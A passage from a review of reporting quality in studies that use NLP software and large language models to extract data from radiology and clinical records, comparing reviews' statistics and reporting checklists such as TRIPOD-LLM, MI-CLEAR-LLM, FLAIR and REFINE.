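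Picking the best-scoring prompt can inflate a score even if nobody tunes the software. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on the same 200 reports, and each prompt would be right 90% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 94% by luck. In practice, prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same reports, so the inflation would be smaller. Readers can allow for it only if the team says how many prompts it tried.

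Cut-offs create a similar problem. Many older systems produce a probability, and the team decides how high it must be for a finding to count as present. Greß and colleagues found that authors rarely reported or justified this cut-off. If a team chose it after seeing the test results, the published F1 would be too high.

The best protection against selective reporting is a protocol that names the main measure, the fields and the test set before the test begins. Only two of the nine studies reviewed by Shankar and colleagues had a registered protocol. Without one, readers usually can't tell whether a team reported its results selectively. The moderate ratings by Chen and colleagues probably reflect this uncertainty and are not evidence that 21 teams hid poor results. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a 2026 review, was more specific and rated studies partly on whether researchers had avoided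 changing their prompts after the fact.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that teams whose LLMs performed badly are less likely to publish. Published results would then make LLMs look better than they are, even if every published paper were complete.

### Radiology compared with other text

*Natural language processing for geriatric syndromes* (Rahman, Guellil and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that used health records to study problems such as falls, dementia and delirium. *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models for Social Determinants* (Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies on patients' social circumstances, such as housing and employment. Of these, 93 used health records, and others used sources such as social media.

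The denominator is all the studies in each review, except for external validation in radiology. A dash means the reviewers gave no count. The agreement figures for registries and breast cancer come from the reviewers' lists of individual studies.

| Review | Text | External validation | Annotator agreement | Code shared | Data shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Radiology reports | 15 of 139 (11%) | 67 of 164 (41%) | 15 of 164 (9%) | 14 of 164 (9%) |
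| Liu and colleagues | Text for registries | 4 of 15 (27%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Cancer records | – | – | – | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | Records of older patients | – | 18 of 65 (28%) | – | 1 of 65 (2%) |
| Greß and colleagues | Urological cancer records | 2 of 14 (14%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | – | – |
| Shankar and colleagues | Breast cancer pathology reports | 1 of 9 (11%) | 5 of 9 (56%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | – |
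| Rajwal and colleagues | Text on social circumstances | – | – | 49 of 142 (35%) | – |

External validation is rare across the reviews. The share is higher among the registry studies, at 27%, but falls to at most 13% without the two that tested only on data from a different period. The reviews also overlap, since the one externally validated study of breast cancer reports is also one of the two that Greß and colleagues found.

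Code sharing is the clearest difference, but publication dates could explain most of it. The radiology studies in the table end in 2019, whereas nearly two thirds of those on social circumstances appeared between 2023 and 2025. Among the newer radiology studies that Reichenpfader and colleagues reviewed, 29% of teams said their code was available, much closer to the figures for other text.

The review by Rahman and colleagues is the fairest one to compare with the radiology reviews. Arlene Casey, who led one of those, co-authored this newer review, and the two teams recorded many of the same items.

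| Item reported | Radiology: Davidson and colleagues (164 studies) | Radiology: Casey and colleagues (same 164) | Older patients: Rahman and colleagues (65 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training set | 104 (63%) | 129 (79%) | 31 (48%) |
| Size of test set | 111 (68%) | 81 (49%) | 24 (37%) |
| Number of annotators | 91 (55%) | – | 33 (51%) |
| Annotator agreement | 67 (41%) | 56 (34%) | 18 (28%) |
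| Data available | 14 (9%) | 14 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

The studies of older patients did worse on every item, even though 44 of the 65 appeared between 2022 and 2024. Cross-validation may explain part of the gap in the reporting of dataset sizes. Thirteen studies used this method, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, so some may have had no separate test set to describe. However, many authors gave the number of patients but not the number of documents.

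The gap in annotator agreement is small enough to be due to chance, especially when compared with the count by Casey and colleagues. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that reporting is worse for clinical notes, and no evidence that it is better.

### How the texts differ

Clinical notes can be much longer than radiology reports. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, call them "verbose and imprecise". Only two of the 15 registry studies gave the length of their documents, which averaged 374 sentences in one and 170 words in the other. Most BERT-type models can process only a few hundred words at a time, so researchers must cut or split longer documents. If they don't explain how, readers can't tell whether the model received the sentence that contained the answer.

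Patients also tend to have many notes, and clinicians often copy passages from one to the next. If a team assigns notes to the training and test sets at random, the same patient, and even the same sentences, can end up in both. Rahman and colleagues found one study that had not kept each patient's notes in the same set. They add that some secure research environments withhold the patient identifiers needed to do this. Authors who use notes therefore need to state whether they split the data by patient or by note. This matters less in a radiology study with one report per patient.

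A radiology report usually describes one examination, whereas a patient's notes may come from doctors, nurses and social workers who use words differently. Rahman and colleagues give the example of "fall", which can mean an accident or a drop in blood pressure. Clinicians also use "delirium" both loosely and as a formal diagnosis. Annotators need rules for these cases and for notes that contradict each other, but only seven of the 65 teams provided their annotation guidelines.

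Pathology reports can be much easier to label because many hospitals use synoptic reports, which list findings under fixed headings. In a Canadian study of such reports, annotators agreed more than 99% of the time and the best model was 97.4% accurate. Easier labelling may help explain why agreement figures are more common in the breast cancer studies, although nine studies are too few to be sure. Greß and colleagues describe a team that left out formal agreement measures because its task was too complex. Readers need these measures most when a task is complex, because annotators have more room to disagree.

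Privacy is a good explanation for the lack of shared data, because notes can contain names, family details and other facts that are hard to remove reliably. Of the 142 studies on social circumstances, 81 used private data. Another 18 used MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised hospital records, so results that outsiders can check come disproportionately from one source. But privacy rules don't prevent a team from reporting how many people labelled its notes, which about half of the studies of older patients left out.

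### Risk-of-bias ratings across the reviews

The shares of studies rated at low risk of bias are not comparable across reviews, because they depend heavily on each review team's criteria. Liu and colleagues and Greß and colleagues both based their assessments on PROBAST but treated external validation very differently. Greß and colleagues rated 12 of 14 studies at high risk of bias in validation, mainly because those studies had only internal tests. Liu and colleagues found no external validation in 11 of 15 studies, but they discuss this gap under the outcome domain, where they rated only one study at high risk.

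Rajwal and colleagues rated 116 of their 142 studies at low risk and none at high risk. Their six-item checklist included items on a clear aim, relevance to the topic and acknowledgement of limitations, but none on external validation or annotator agreement. Its cut-offs also overlapped, so studies that met three criteria could count as either moderate or high risk. The reviewers rated all of these studies as moderate.

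## Reviews of large language model studies

Most of the reviews described so far judged studies by criteria designed for older software. In 2024, researchers released two checklists for LLM studies: MI-CLEAR-LLM, a short list of minimum items, and TRIPOD-LLM, the longer guideline that Passweg and colleagues followed. Both cover details such as the model version and the prompt wording. Reviewers who checked for these details find that authors almost always name the model but usually leave out much of what another team would need to repeat the test.

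### Radiology papers up to 2024

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covers 246 radiology studies published between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the end of 2024. Three reviewers chose only key items from the two checklists, extracted the data independently and settled disagreements by consensus. They note that their results describe the reporting of LLM use, not the overall reporting quality of the studies.

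The table shows the main counts for all 246 studies and for the 93 on radiology reports. An API is an interface through which a program sends text to a model without a chat window. A dash means the reviewers gave no figure.

| Item reported | All 246 studies | 93 studies of radiology reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | 246 (100%) | 93 (100%) |
| Exact model version | 68 (27.6%) | – |
| Date of access | 88 (35.8%) | – |
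| Both exact version and date | – | 20 (21.5%) |
| Use of an API | 62 (25.2%) | – |
| Full prompts | 101 (41.1%) | 40 (43.0%) |
| Number of attempts per query | 56 (22.8%) | – |
| Randomness settings, such as temperature | 41 (16.7%) | 16 (17.2%) |

Another 81 studies gave part of a prompt or some examples, and 64 (26.0%) gave no prompt at all.

An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so readers need to know how many times the researchers asked it. In 190 studies this number was missing, so readers can't tell whether the published result came from the only run or from the best of several. Of the 56 studies that reported it, 51 had repeated their queries. Of those 51, 42 explained how they combined the answers, but only 28 analysed how consistent the answers were.

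In their main table, Suh and colleagues count 41 studies (16.7%) that reported randomness settings, but in their text they count 34 (13.8%). They do not explain the difference. Their discussion uses 13.8% for temperature alone, so perhaps 34 studies reported the temperature and seven reported only some other setting. By either count, at least five in six studies reported no randomness settings.

Some authors probably had no temperature setting to report, because chat websites do not normally let users choose one, whereas APIs often do. These authors could still have reported that they used a website, so readers would know the temperature was outside the authors' control.

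Statistical reporting was weak too. In 82 studies, researchers compared three or more readers, counting both people and models. Only 15 of these teams adjusted their p-values for the number of comparisons, and only 11 used a statistical method designed for several readers. Comparing five models with each other involves ten pairs. If all five were equally accurate, unadjusted tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one "significant" difference nearly 30% of the time. Four teams said they did not adjust because their studies were exploratory.

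### The data extraction studies

The 93 studies of radiology reporting covered seven topics, including writing a report's impression and simplifying reports for patients. Data extraction was the sole topic of 28 studies, and two more combined it with sorting reports into categories. Suh and colleagues do not give separate reporting figures for these 30 studies.

The totals for all 93 studies still limit how many of the 30 extraction studies could have reported some items. Only 16 of the 93 gave any randomness settings, so at least 14 extraction studies must have omitted them. At least ten extraction studies omitted the exact version, the date of access, or both. The totals set no useful limit for prompts, because at least 30 of the 93 studies gave full prompts and at least 30 did not, so the extraction studies could all belong to either group.

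The best guess is that extraction studies were reported about as well as the rest. Full prompts appeared in 43% of the 93 reporting studies and 40% of the other 153, and randomness settings appeared in 17% and 16%, respectively. Extraction studies could have reported settings more often than average, because teams that process thousands of reports need an API and may have to choose a temperature, but the published totals don't show whether they did.

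### Before and after July 2024

Suh and colleagues also compared studies published before 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online, with those published on or after that date. Only one reporting item changed by more than chance could easily explain, and it was reported less well in the later studies.

| Prompts | Before (124 studies) | On or after (122 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Given in full | 64 (51.6%) | 37 (30.3%) |
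| Given in part | 32 (25.8%) | 49 (40.2%) |
| Not given | 28 (22.6%) | 36 (29.5%) |

Fewer studies gave full prompts, and most of the difference was in studies that gave part of a prompt rather than none. The cause is unclear. A checklist that asks for full prompts is unlikely to have made authors withhold them, and the reviewers found no trend within either period. The later studies may have differed in some way that affected how prompts were presented, such as using longer ones.

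The comparison is a poor test of whether checklists work. The later group covers only about five months, and a medical paper often takes longer than that to go from submission to publication. Most authors in this group had probably finished writing before they could have read TRIPOD-LLM, which was still a preprint at the time. The other checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, did not appear until 12 September 2024, after some papers in the later group had been published. Suh and colleagues acknowledge the problem of publication lag.

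The groups were also too small to reveal modest progress. Authors reported the exact model version in 26.6% of the earlier studies and 28.7% of the later ones, but a true improvement of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Suh and colleagues describe the rise in ethics approval as significant, but its p-value of 0.01 is above their corrected threshold of 0.002. Their approval percentages also cover only the studies that mentioned ethics review, and that share fell slightly, from 73.4% to 70.5%.

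The results are more useful as a baseline than as a test of the checklists. A better test would use papers submitted well after the checklists appeared and, ideally, compare journals that require a completed checklist with similar journals that do not.

### Leading medical journals

Another team reviewed 159 LLM studies published between 30 November 2022 and 25 June 2024 in journals in the top tenth of their fields by impact factor. Impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal. Only 18 of the studies were related to radiology. The studies appeared before either checklist was published, so this review is also a baseline. The reviewers divided the six items of MI-CLEAR-LLM into 14 components.

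| Component reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | 159 of 159 | 100% |
| Version | 154 of 159 | 96.9% |
| Manufacturer | 146 of 159 | 91.8% |
| Cut-off date of the model's training data | 86 of 159 | 54.1% |
| Whether the model could use information from the web | 10 of 159 | 6.3% |
| Date of the queries | 81 of 159 | 50.9% |
| Handling of randomness | 24 of 159 | 15.1% |
| Exact wording of prompts | 78 of 159 | 49.1% |
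| Separate or shared chat sessions | 54 of 159 | 34.0% |
| Queries entered together or one after another | 55 of 159 | 34.6% |
| Steps taken to create the prompts | 74 of 159 | 46.5% |
| Reasons for the wording chosen | 25 of 159 | 15.7% |
| Whether test data had a role in training or prompt writing | 21 of 159 | 13.2% |
| Web addresses of test data taken from the internet | 43 of 76 | 56.6% |

The median study met six of the 14 components. This total overstates reporting quality, because the model's name, version and manufacturer account for 45% of the credit the reviewers gave. The average study met about 3.5 of the other 11 components.

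The 15.1% figure for randomness, which Suh and colleagues also cite, means that 24 studies adequately reported how they handled varying answers. In 134 studies, the authors did not say how many times they asked the model each question. Only 20 teams analysed whether repeated answers agreed.

The reporting rates for model version, 96.9% in the journal review and 27.6% in the radiology review, are hard to compare because the reviewers almost certainly applied different standards. Suh and colleagues required the "exact version", while the journal reviewers seem to have accepted a general label such as "GPT-4", which can cover several releases.

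The other overlapping items are easier to compare. Studies in leading journals more often reported the date of use (51% versus 36%) and full prompts (49% versus 41%), but less often reported the number of attempts (16% versus 23%). Publication in a leading journal is therefore a weak guide to whether a paper fully describes its LLM use.

One component that matters especially for extraction is whether each query had its own chat session. If a team pastes 100 reports into the same chat, details from one patient's report could affect the model's answer about the next. Two thirds of the studies did not report this.

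Authors reported in only 21 studies whether the test data had a role in training or prompt writing. Overlap with training data is a serious concern when researchers test a model on exam questions or published cases, which it may have learned from the internet. In radiology, 71 of the 109 studies that tested LLMs on diagnostic cases used public data, and none of these teams reworded the cases. A hospital's private reports are much less likely to be in a model's training data, but a team can still refine its prompt on the same reports it uses for the final test.

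### Keeping only the best model

Nearly half of the radiology teams (116 of 246) tested more than one model, so they could choose which results to emphasise. Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, estimated how much such a choice can matter. They reviewed 247 studies from a January 2025 search, 211 of which provided usable scores. Their main analysis averaged the scores of all the models in each study, and a second used only the best model's score.

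Keeping only the best model raised average scores by 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the metric. Average accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.78.

This probably understates the effect in studies that compared several models. In a study of one model, the best score and the average are the same, so these studies shrink the overall difference. If about half of the 247 studies tested several models, as in radiology, keeping only the best score would have raised the accuracy of a typical study in that half by roughly 0.1.

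Part of the increase is real, however, because some models are better than others. A hospital that plans to use the best model has good reason to look at its score, but that score is misleading if readers take it as typical of LLMs. It is likely to be somewhat too high even for the winning model, because part of a narrow lead on a small test can be luck. Matsuoka and colleagues did not separate luck from real differences between models.

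The reviewers also checked whether better-reported studies had different scores. They gave each study up to five points for reporting, one each for naming the model, giving a version or date, giving the sample size, comparing at least two models and using at least two measures. Leaving out the studies with fewer than three points, about a quarter of the total, changed the average scores by at most 0.004, so those studies must have scored within roughly 0.02 of the others on average.

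Davidson and colleagues also found no clear link between reporting quality and performance, but both their check and this one are weakened by using only published scores. The five points also omit the prompt, the number of attempts and the temperature, so a paper could score full marks without describing how its authors used the model. Two of the points reward a study's design rather than its reporting.

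The review used an LLM to sort the results into categories, and the team checked the sorting with an automated consistency test instead of human readers. Some of the categories are odd, such as fairness, which included ratings of how "concise" an answer was. The accuracy category is clearer, but it combines accuracy, F1 and similar measures from very different tasks, so the averages of 0.73 and 0.78 do not estimate how well LLMs extract data.

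### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Authors who published in 2025 and 2026 had more time to use the checklists, but the reviews of their work cover tasks other than data extraction. The most recent review, *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* (Cha, 2026), includes 43 publications from a search up to 24 July 2026, of which 38 appeared in 2025 or 2026. Most tested a model's answers to clinical questions or invented cases.

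| Item reported | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model or version | 33 of 43 | 77% |
| Interface used | 14 of 43 | 33% |
| Full prompt | 12 of 43 | 28% |
| Date of access | 8 of 43 | 19% |
| Handling of varying answers | 6 of 43 | 14% |
| Generation settings, such as temperature | 5 of 43 | 12% |

Rehabilitation studies reported full prompts, access dates, variation in answers and model settings less often than radiology studies up to 2024 did. They reported the model version more often, but the standards may again differ. Rehabilitation researchers may report less than radiologists in general, so we can't conclude from these figures that practice has failed to improve. Still, incomplete reporting continued well after the checklists appeared.

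Reviews in other specialties found similar gaps. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* covers 31 studies related to the meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Only three fully reported settings such as temperature, although 23 gave enough detail about their prompts for others to reproduce them. Its reviewers suggest that differences between prompting methods may partly reflect unreported settings. In *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, reviewers applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine. Most authors described their background and aims adequately but often omitted details of the model and prompts, and few shared code.

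*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, examined 229 studies that used LLMs for tasks such as screening research papers and extracting data from them. The review searched for studies up to 1 December 2025 and assessed 440 tasks. The most worrying result is that, for all but one task, the studies did not report locking the test set before refining the prompt, which means setting the test data aside so that nobody can adjust the prompt to fit them.

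Readers of almost every paper could not tell whether the final test was fair, although some teams may have locked their test data without saying so, and others may not have refined their prompts at all. The average reporting score was 0.30 out of 1 for model details and 0.12 for information about a study protocol.

Lai and colleagues nevertheless rated the risk of bias as low in 60.6% of their assessments, so a low rating does not mean that a team documented this safeguard. Authors claimed better performance than a comparator for 64.8% of the tasks. They claimed readiness for practical use for 47.5%, nearly always with qualifications.

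Extracting data from research papers is not equivalent to extracting it from hospital records, because papers are easier to obtain and a model may have seen some of them in training. But refining a prompt works the same way for both, and Lai and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how seldom authors report keeping prompt refinement separate from testing.

### Older and newer gaps compared

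The table compares the results of Davidson and colleagues with those of newer reviews. The percentages for LLM studies come from Suh and colleagues, except the last, which comes from the review of leading journals. The figures out of nine come from Shankar and colleagues, whose review of studies on breast cancer reports included some BERT-type models. The figures out of 21 come from *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, a review of studies from 2025 and 2026 that combined LLMs with components such as explicit rules. A dash means the reviews in that column did not count the item.

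| Item reported | Radiology studies, 2015–2019 | LLM studies |
|---|---|---|
| How reports were sampled | 43% | – |
| Size of test set | 68% | – |
| Annotator agreement | 41% | 5 of 9 |
| External validation | 11% | 1 of 9; 9 of 21 |
| Code available | 9% | 4 of 9; 9 of 21 |
| Exact model version | – | 28% |
| Full prompts | – | 41% |
| Number of attempts | – | 23% |
| Randomness settings | – | 17% |
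| Whether test data had a role in training or prompt writing | – | 13% |

External validation is still lacking, at least in studies close to data extraction. The higher share among the 21 recent studies comes from a small and specialised field. Al Zaabi (2025), in *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology*, found that 53 of 67 radiology studies from 2022 to 2024 used a single centre. The other 14 used several centres, which does not necessarily mean they were externally validated.

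External validation also needs a slightly different meaning when researchers use a ready-made LLM. Although no hospital trained the model, a team that refines its prompt on its own reports fits the prompt to local wording. An external test would therefore apply the finished prompt, unchanged, to reports from another hospital.

Code sharing has improved, and the improvement is larger if published prompts are counted. In a study that only prompts a model, the prompt replaces much of what researchers previously did with hand-written rules or trained software. Readers could obtain the code in 9% of the older radiology studies, while 41% of the newer ones published their full prompts. Readers can therefore see how the researchers instructed the software in more studies, but in most they still can't tell exactly which version of the model the researchers used.

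The number of attempts and the temperature are largely new concerns. Hand-written rules give the same answer every time, and trained classifiers normally do too, so earlier reviewers had no reason to ask about either. Tuning on the test data is an old problem, but it is now easier to do because anyone can reword a prompt in seconds and check the score again, often without thinking of this as development.

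Newer reviews omit several items that older reviews covered. Suh and colleagues recorded whether test data came from a hospital, a public source or the researchers themselves, but not how researchers selected reports or whether annotators agreed on the labels. They gave no breakdown of performance measures for the 93 studies of radiology reporting. Among the 109 studies of diagnostic cases, 88 reported accuracy and only 14 reported sensitivity and specificity. If extraction studies follow the same pattern, many lack the figures a hospital needs to calculate precision for its own reports.

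Reviews of extraction studies have the opposite gap. Shankar and colleagues examined annotator agreement and external validation, but they used TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for prediction models, because they had registered their methods before TRIPOD-LLM was available. They acknowledge that TRIPOD-LLM may better capture prompts, temperature and model versions. None of these reviews counted both kinds of item, those on annotation and validation and those on model use, in a large set of LLM extraction studies. An extraction paper could report every item on model use that Suh and colleagues counted without disclosing that one person had labelled 80 hand-picked reports.

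## Reporting standards for extraction studies

Only some reporting checklists would expose that single annotator and those 80 hand-picked reports. TRIPOD-LLM includes an item on how many people labelled the data, but MI-CLEAR-LLM doesn't. Two more checklists for LLM studies, FLAIR and REFINE, appeared in February 2026. All four deal with the model or the prompt, but their developers designed them for wider uses than data extraction, and some details that strongly affect an extraction study's score aren't covered by any of them.

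### What a checklist is and how experts build one

A reporting checklist lists the facts a paper should contain. Authors typically complete a form that gives the page or section where each fact appears. Editors and peer reviewers can use the form to find gaps, but a completed form doesn't mean the study was sound.

Reviewers judge risk of bias with tools such as PROBAST, but they can't apply these tools properly if papers omit the relevant facts. In *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information*, reviewers used QUADAS-2, a risk-of-bias tool for studies of diagnostic tests. They rated two of the 28 studies at high risk because they lacked a clearly defined reference standard. The 20 unclear ratings concerned annotator agreement. Fuller reporting might have changed those ratings to "low" or "high", but it would not have made any label more accurate.

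Checklist developers often use a Delphi process, in which experts vote anonymously on draft items over several rounds. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) describe theirs in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*. Three organisers drafted 39 items from earlier guidelines and research. A panel of 54 experts then voted to keep each item, keep it with changes or remove it, or said they were unsure. An item stayed if at least 75% voted to keep it, with or without changes. If a third or more of those voters wanted changes, the organisers revised the item and put it to a second vote. Panellists could also propose new items. After the second round, the organisers and three panellists settled the wording.

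Anonymous voting makes it harder for a few senior people to dominate, but it still measures only expert opinion. The REFINE panel did not test whether studies that omit an item report inflated accuracy. It also rejected very little: all 39 draft items passed the first round, all 13 new or revised items passed the second, and the final list has 44. Experts have little reason to reject a reporting item when other people will have to report it.

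In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) used a different method to develop a checklist on summarising medical text. Their 11 experts met in person, had to agree unanimously, and cut the draft from 44 items to 24. The shorter list may be easier to use, but open discussion gives confident speakers more influence.

### The four main checklists

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for prediction models. The group that developed it used a shortened Delphi process and included Gary Collins and Karel Moons, who helped develop the original TRIPOD. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and researchers select those that fit their study design and task. A test of an existing model on old reports counts as an "LLM evaluation" design. The task is "classification"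 if the model chooses from fixed labels, or "text processing" if it picks out terms such as drug names. About 40 of the subitems apply to a typical extraction study.

Of the four standards, TRIPOD-LLM has the strongest requirements for reporting labels. Authors must provide their annotation guidelines with examples, the number of annotators and their experience, the share of the data that more than one person labelled, and the agreement between annotators. They must also report the number of documents with and without the label, which a hospital needs to adjust precision for its own patients.

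The guideline is weaker on prompts. Authors must explain how they designed and chose the prompt and which data they used, but no item explicitly requires them to report the full prompt. The items on a study protocol and registration apply only to LLMs tested as part of clinical work, so a team that tests a model on old reports need not say whether it had a protocol to guard against selective reporting.

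MI-CLEAR-LLM is much narrower. Park, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, wrote the first version, with six items, mainly for studies that used chat websites. They were five radiologists, some of them journal editors, and they describe no Delphi process. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in an update with the same title, added items for APIs and for models that hospitals run themselves. The update has eight categories:

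- the model's identity, including its exact version
- how the researchers accessed it
- the type of input data
- any adaptation, such as further training
- how they developed the prompt
- how they submitted the queries
- how they handled randomness
- whether the test data were independent

The last category is probably the most valuable for an extraction study. Authors must disclose any overlap between the test reports and the data used for training or prompt writing. Park and colleagues also recommend saying whether the people who wrote the prompt had seen the test reports. Someone who remembers that several test reports say "cannot exclude" could write a rule for that phrase into the prompt without reusing any of the reports.

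One of their examples of good reporting is a study of liver MRI. Three radiologists wrote 160 fictitious reports. The team used 20 to develop the prompt and 140 for an internal test, then tested the model on 72 real reports by 17 radiologists. Readers can see at once that the internal test used fictitious reports, and can give more weight to the test on real ones.

MI-CLEAR-LLM has no items on annotators, accuracy measures or the number of test reports. Park and colleagues intended it to accompany a broader guideline, so a paper that follows only MI-CLEAR-LLM can still omit most of what a reader needs to judge the labels.

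Kottlors, Iuga and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for Reporting Studies on Large Language Models in Radiology*, produced FLAIR, a reporting guideline specific to radiology. They reviewed 57 LLM studies published between May 2023 and March 2024, which are now old for this field, to find candidate items. Twenty international experts then chose 32 items through a Delphi process. The items fall into six categories, and an extraction study would need to cover at least the first four: general information, including the data input; prompts and any fine-tuning; performance metrics; and ethics and data transparency. The other two cover putting a model into use, including its risks, and optional extras.

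REFINE covers LLMs and other large general-purpose models, including those that process images. Its 57 developers came from 17 countries, but 68% specialised in AI for radiology, and just over half worked in Germany or the United States. Its 44 items range from the model's version to its use in a clinic. For an extraction study, researchers must provide the full prompt and its earlier versions, the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among answers, and an analysis of errors. They must also confirm that they used no test data to improve the prompt.

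Mese and colleagues also address the term "validation", which has confused reviewers of older studies. REFINE never uses it for a dataset. It uses "testing" for a single final evaluation on unseen cases, and "internal" or "external" to show where the cases came from.

### How the checklists compare

The first 15 rows of the table are the criteria that Davidson and colleagues applied to older radiology studies, and the other 11 are specific to LLMs. "Partly" means an item covers the subject without clearly including that detail. Numbers in brackets identify the items. The FLAIR column gives the category whose title best fits the subject, but this doesn't guarantee that one of the 32 items covers it. A dash means no title clearly fits.

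| Detail | TRIPOD-LLM | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | FLAIR | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How reports were sampled | Partly (5a, 16a) | No | Data input | Partly (4.2, 4.6) |
| Same or comparable scanners | No | No | – | No |
| Dataset larger than 200 | Size only (16b) | No | Data input | Partly (4.6) |
| Size of training set | Yes (16b, 16d) | No | Data input | Yes (1.3) |
| Size of test set | Yes (16b, 16d) | No | Data input | Partly (4.6) |
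| Size of validation set | Yes (16d) | No | Data input | Partly (2.1) |
| Size of annotated dataset | Partly (8b, 16b) | No | Data input | Partly (4.6) |
| Annotators' expertise | Yes (8c) | No | – | Yes (4.7) |
| Number of annotators | Yes (8b) | No | – | Yes (4.7) |
| Annotator agreement | Yes (8b) | No | – | Partly (4.7, 5.2) |
| Precision | Partly (7c, 17) | No | Performance metrics | Partly (5.1) |
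| Recall | Partly (7c, 17) | No | Performance metrics | Partly (5.1) |
| External validation | Partly (5a, 16b) | Partly | – | Yes (4.10) |
| Data availability | Yes (14e) | Partly | Data transparency | Yes (1.7) |
| Code availability | Yes (14f) | Partly | – | Yes (1.7) |
| Exact model version | Yes (6a) | Yes | General information | Yes (1.1) |
| Date of use | Yes (7c) | Yes | General information | Partly (1.1) |
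| Chat website, API or local model | Partly (7c) | Yes | General information | Yes (1.6) |
| Full prompt | Partly (6c, 9a) | Yes | Prompting | Yes (2.3) |
| How the prompt was developed | Yes (9a) | Yes | Prompting | Yes (2.1) |
| Data used to develop the prompt | Yes (9b) | Yes | Prompting | Yes (2.1) |
| Temperature and similar settings | Yes (6c) | Yes | – | Yes (3.1) |
| Number of attempts and how combined | Partly (6c) | Yes | – | Yes (3.2, 3.3) |
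| Separate or shared chat sessions | No | Yes | – | Yes (2.5) |
| Overlap between test and other data | Partly (5a, 9b) | Yes | – | Yes (4.4, 4.10) |
| Output format and later processing | Yes (6d) | No | – | Yes (2.6) |

REFINE comes closest to covering everything, but surprisingly, it does not cover how often annotators disagreed. Item 4.7 covers the number of annotators and how they settled disagreements. Item 5.2 covers agreement, but between people who judge the model's output. In many extraction studies nobody does this, because the researchers compare the output with labels made earlier.

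TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM each cover most of what the other omits, so they are probably the best pair for an extraction study. Authors who prefer a single checklist could use REFINE and also report annotator agreement.

Other checklists suit particular kinds of study:

- **CLAIM 2024** has 44 items for AI that analyses medical images. It fits a project that uses extracted labels to train image-reading software.
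- **DEAL** has one route for teams that develop a model and another for those that use one off the shelf, as Mese and colleagues describe. It is an alternative to TRIPOD-LLM for either kind of extraction study.
- **MI-CLAIM-GEN** extends an older checklist for clinical AI, MI-CLAIM, to generative models. It is most useful to teams that build or retrain one.
- **STARD-AI** is for studies of how accurately AI diagnoses patients, a purpose set out in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*. It fits if researchers compare the software's output with the patient's true condition, and not just with the report.

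Checklists for chatbot advice (CHART) and summarisation (MEDAI-LLM-SUMM) are a poor fit for extraction studies. They concentrate on judging free text, which can be acceptable in many forms, whereas researchers can check each extracted field against a label.

### Details that fall between the checklists

Four details can substantially change an extraction study's score, but no item in TRIPOD-LLM, MI-CLEAR-LLM or REFINE clearly requires them, and FLAIR's category titles do not mention them.

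Reporting standards come closest to covering the definition of each field. TRIPOD-LLM requires studies to define the outcome and supply their annotation guidelines. But a study may have 40 fields, and a general statement that the outcome was "imaging findings" could pass as a definition. Readers need to know, for example, whether "nodule: present" includes a nodule that a surgeon has since removed.

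Authors also need to say how they scored partly correct answers. Suppose 100 reports each describe one nodule, and the software gives the exact location for 80, the correct lung but not the lobe for 12, and a wrong answer for eight. Its accuracy is 80% if only exact answers count, 86% if partial answers earn half a point, and 92% if they earn a full point. TRIPOD-LLM and REFINE both require authors to describe their measures, but authors could name "accuracy" without saying how they scored partial answers.

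The treatment of "not mentioned" can matter even more. In a hypothetical study, software extracts ten fields from each of 300 reports, giving 3,000 answers. The reports contain no information for 2,400 of these fields, and the software correctly leaves 2,376 of them empty. It gets 480 of the other 600 right.

| Fields counted | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 2,856 of 3,000 | 95.2% |
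| Only fields the report mentions | 480 of 600 | 80.0% |

Both figures are legitimate, but a hospital that wants to know how well the software reads what radiologists wrote needs the second. The checklists' items on missing data don't resolve this, because they cover gaps in the dataset, whereas "not mentioned" is often the correct answer.

Finally, authors should report results for every field. REFINE covers the reporting of results by subgroup, such as age or disease, and TRIPOD-LLM requires performance on the measures chosen in advance. A team could satisfy both by reporting only averages across all fields, even if the software failed badly on one field.

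Sampling also needs a clearer item. TRIPOD-LLM requires authors to give the source of their data and show how many documents entered each stage. They could do both without saying whether they selected reports consecutively, at random or by keyword search.

### A methods paragraph before and after

This invented paragraph is typical of a short LLM extraction paper:

> We used GPT-4o to extract findings from 500 chest CT reports from our hospital. Experienced radiologists annotated the reports. We optimised the prompt through iterative testing and validated the model on the dataset. The model achieved an accuracy of 96%.

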